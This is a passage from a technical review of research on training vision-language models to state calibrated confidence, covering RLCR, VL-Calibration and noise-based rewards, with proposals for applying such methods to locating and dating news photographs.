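|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.52 |
| 4B, after training | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.76 |
| 8B, before training | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.55 |
| 8B, after training | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.76 |

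The paper's text gives the 8B model's original ECE as 0.204, but the ECEs it reports for the separate benchmarks average 0.401. A 30B version had an ECE of 0.082 after training.

Part of the fall in ECE comes from higher accuracy. If the 4B model had always been about 94% confident, the rise in accuracy alone would have cut its ECE from 0.42 to 0.21. The higher AUROC is better evidence that its confidence became more informative.

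RLCR, trained on the same problems, had already lowered the 4B model's ECE to 0.167. Splitting the confidence in two barely changed it (0.164). Most of the further improvement came from adding information about the picture. Supervising the visual part lowered ECE to 0.121, and penalising visually uncertain words more heavily in wrong answers lowered it to 0.098.

When the researchers removed the images from mathematics problems, the 4B model's average confidence was 70% before training, 53% after RLCR and 22% after VL-Calibration. With the images present, it was 93%, 94% and 83%. A model whose confidence drops sharply when the image is missing would be less likely to name a city for a photograph that failed to load.

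Gains were smaller on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures. These questions require general knowledge, so they probably resemble place recognition more than geometry problems do. The 8B model's ECE was 0.057 before training and 0.059 afterwards, but its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.69.

### Whether confidence depends on the reasoning

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026) reports that VL-Calibration lowered ECE, but the model's stated confidence still barely depended on its own description and reasoning. The study measures this dependence in two ways.

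The first measure compares the model's confidence when it can read its own description and reasoning with its confidence when researchers hide them and leave only the picture, the question and its answer. The second measure is how much more confidence the model gives to a correct text than to versions with a single error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. It uses 18,295 sets of correct and incorrect versions written by other models. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks, with the last two rows in percentage points.

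| | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| Own text visible minus hidden | +4.3 | −1.2 | +7.9 | −1.8 |
| Correct text minus flawed text | +5.9 | +5.3 | +8.4 | +6.5 |

After training, hiding the model's own text no longer lowered its confidence on average. The 4B model's change of −1.2 was too small to distinguish from zero. Confidence also did not fall systematically after the model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", even though 57% of the trained 4B model's responses contained at least one.

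The first measure is weaker evidence than it looks because it averages rises and falls in confidence, which can cancel out. Suppose a model's description makes it 20 points more confident about half the photographs, where it finds a clear clue, and 20 points less confident about the others. The average change is zero, even though the description changes the model's confidence about every photograph. A better test would be whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well when the description is hidden.

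The second measure has a different weakness. When the error is in the description or the reasoning, the final answer is still correct, so a model that checks the answer against the picture can reasonably remain confident. Some errors are also hard to spot. When another vision-language model judged 400 pairs of each kind, it identified the flawed version only 72% to 76% of the time.

The result of a further experiment is harder to dismiss. The researchers gave the trained 4B model different candidate answers after the same description and reasoning, and its confidence hardly changed in 78% to 89% of comparisons, up from 58% to 72% before training.

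A model can learn which questions it tends to get wrong without consulting its own reasoning, and the AUROC of 0.76 shows that the trained models' confidence helps to find errors. On familiar kinds of picture, how the model arrives at its confidence therefore matters little to users, as long as claims at 80% are right 80% of the time. The explanation beside the number may still mislead them. A user who reads "80%, because the sign is in Turkish" may think the sign produced the figure, and if they notice that the sign is really in Azerbaijani, they can't tell how far to lower it.

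The objection is stronger for unfamiliar pictures. Suppose a model has learned to give 80% confidence whenever a photograph contains readable signs, because it was right that often in training. After an earthquake, many of the readable signs are on foreign rescue vehicles, and the model is right only 40% of the time. It will still give 80% unless its confidence depends on its description of the photograph, in which case noting that the only sign is on a vehicle could lower the figure.

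The study also tested VL-Calibration on samples from two broader sets of picture questions, MM-Vet and GQA. For the 4B model, ECE rose slightly on both, from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet and from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA. For the 8B model, it fell on both, from 0.405 to 0.344 and from 0.338 to 0.246. AUROC changed by about 0.01 or less in every case, although it had risen by more than 0.2 on the ten main benchmarks. So the training's main benefit, better separation of right and wrong answers, didn't carry over. This is a good reason to test a trained model on new kinds of photograph before trusting its stated confidence, though it doesn't prove that ignoring the reasoning was the cause.

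### Lowering confidence for degraded images

Pictures of breaking news are often dark, blurred or heavily compressed, and a model may be almost as confident about them as about clear pictures. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, added more and more noise to the parts of images that contained the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply while confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities, stayed almost the same.

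They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions, each with an original image and a noisy copy. One part of the reward was higher when the model was less confident about the noisy copy. Another part added the model's confidence to the reward when it answered correctly on the original image and subtracted it when it answered incorrectly.

After training, the model's confidence fell more on noisy images, by 1.39 instead of 0.32 on the paper's scale, which uses logarithms of probabilities. Pixelating the image or changing the viewpoint had raised confidence slightly before training, but lowered it afterwards. ECE on undamaged images barely improved, from 0.646 to 0.622, and a 3.4 percentage point rise in accuracy on the same benchmark could explain all of that change.

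The form of the reward may be part of the problem. If the model has a chance *p* of being right and states a confidence *C*, the second part of the reward averages (2*p* − 1) × *C*. When *p* is 60%, this is 0.2 × *C*, which is highest at 100% confidence. When *p* is below 50%, it is highest at zero confidence. By contrast, when *p* is 60%, the expected Brier penalty is smallest at 60% confidence.

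Image quality is also an imperfect guide to how confident a provenance claim should be. A badly blurred picture of the Eiffel Tower may still clearly show Paris, while a sharp picture of an empty field could have been taken almost anywhere. Rewarding any drop in confidence could make a model underconfident about the first without making it more cautious about the second. Scoring the answers to the damaged copies as well would help, because the model would then learn to lower its confidence only where damage makes errors more likely.

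### No training on place or date so far

None of these studies trained or tested a model on where or when a photograph was taken, and no published method appears to train a model's stated confidence on such questions. Researchers have trained models to locate photographs using other rewards. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization*, reward a model according to the distance between its answer and the true coordinates. *HoloGeo* (2026) includes a reward for reasoning that a second model judges valid. Both rewards can improve the model's guess, but neither requires it to say how likely the guess is to be right.

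The closest method is GeoPAVE, described in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026). It proposes up to three places for a photograph, lowers its confidence in a place when the clues conflict, and then searches for outside evidence to check its guesses. The confidence adjustment is an intermediate step in the system's processing, so it doesn't show that a model can learn to state calibrated confidence about places.

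RLCR's reward could be applied to places, but it would need a change to handle different levels of specificity. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right about Turkey and a 60% chance of being right about Izmir. If it states those chances as its confidence, its expected reward is 0.9² = 0.81 for "Turkey" and 0.6² = 0.36 for "Izmir", so a model that can choose how specific to be will learn to name only the country. A developer could instead require a separate claim and confidence at each level, which would bring the expected total to 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17. Adding a city guess with honest confidence can't lower the expected total, even when the guess is very unlikely to be right, because the square of its chance of being right is never negative. The product can then show only the claims that are reliable enough.

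Dates could work the same way, with separate confidences for the decade, the year and the month. The training photographs, like those in a test set, would need labels at each level, and some should contain almost no clues. The developer should keep whole countries and news events out of training and use them for the final test. RLCR's calibration error was seven times as high on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, and a test on more photographs from the same events would not reveal such a gap.
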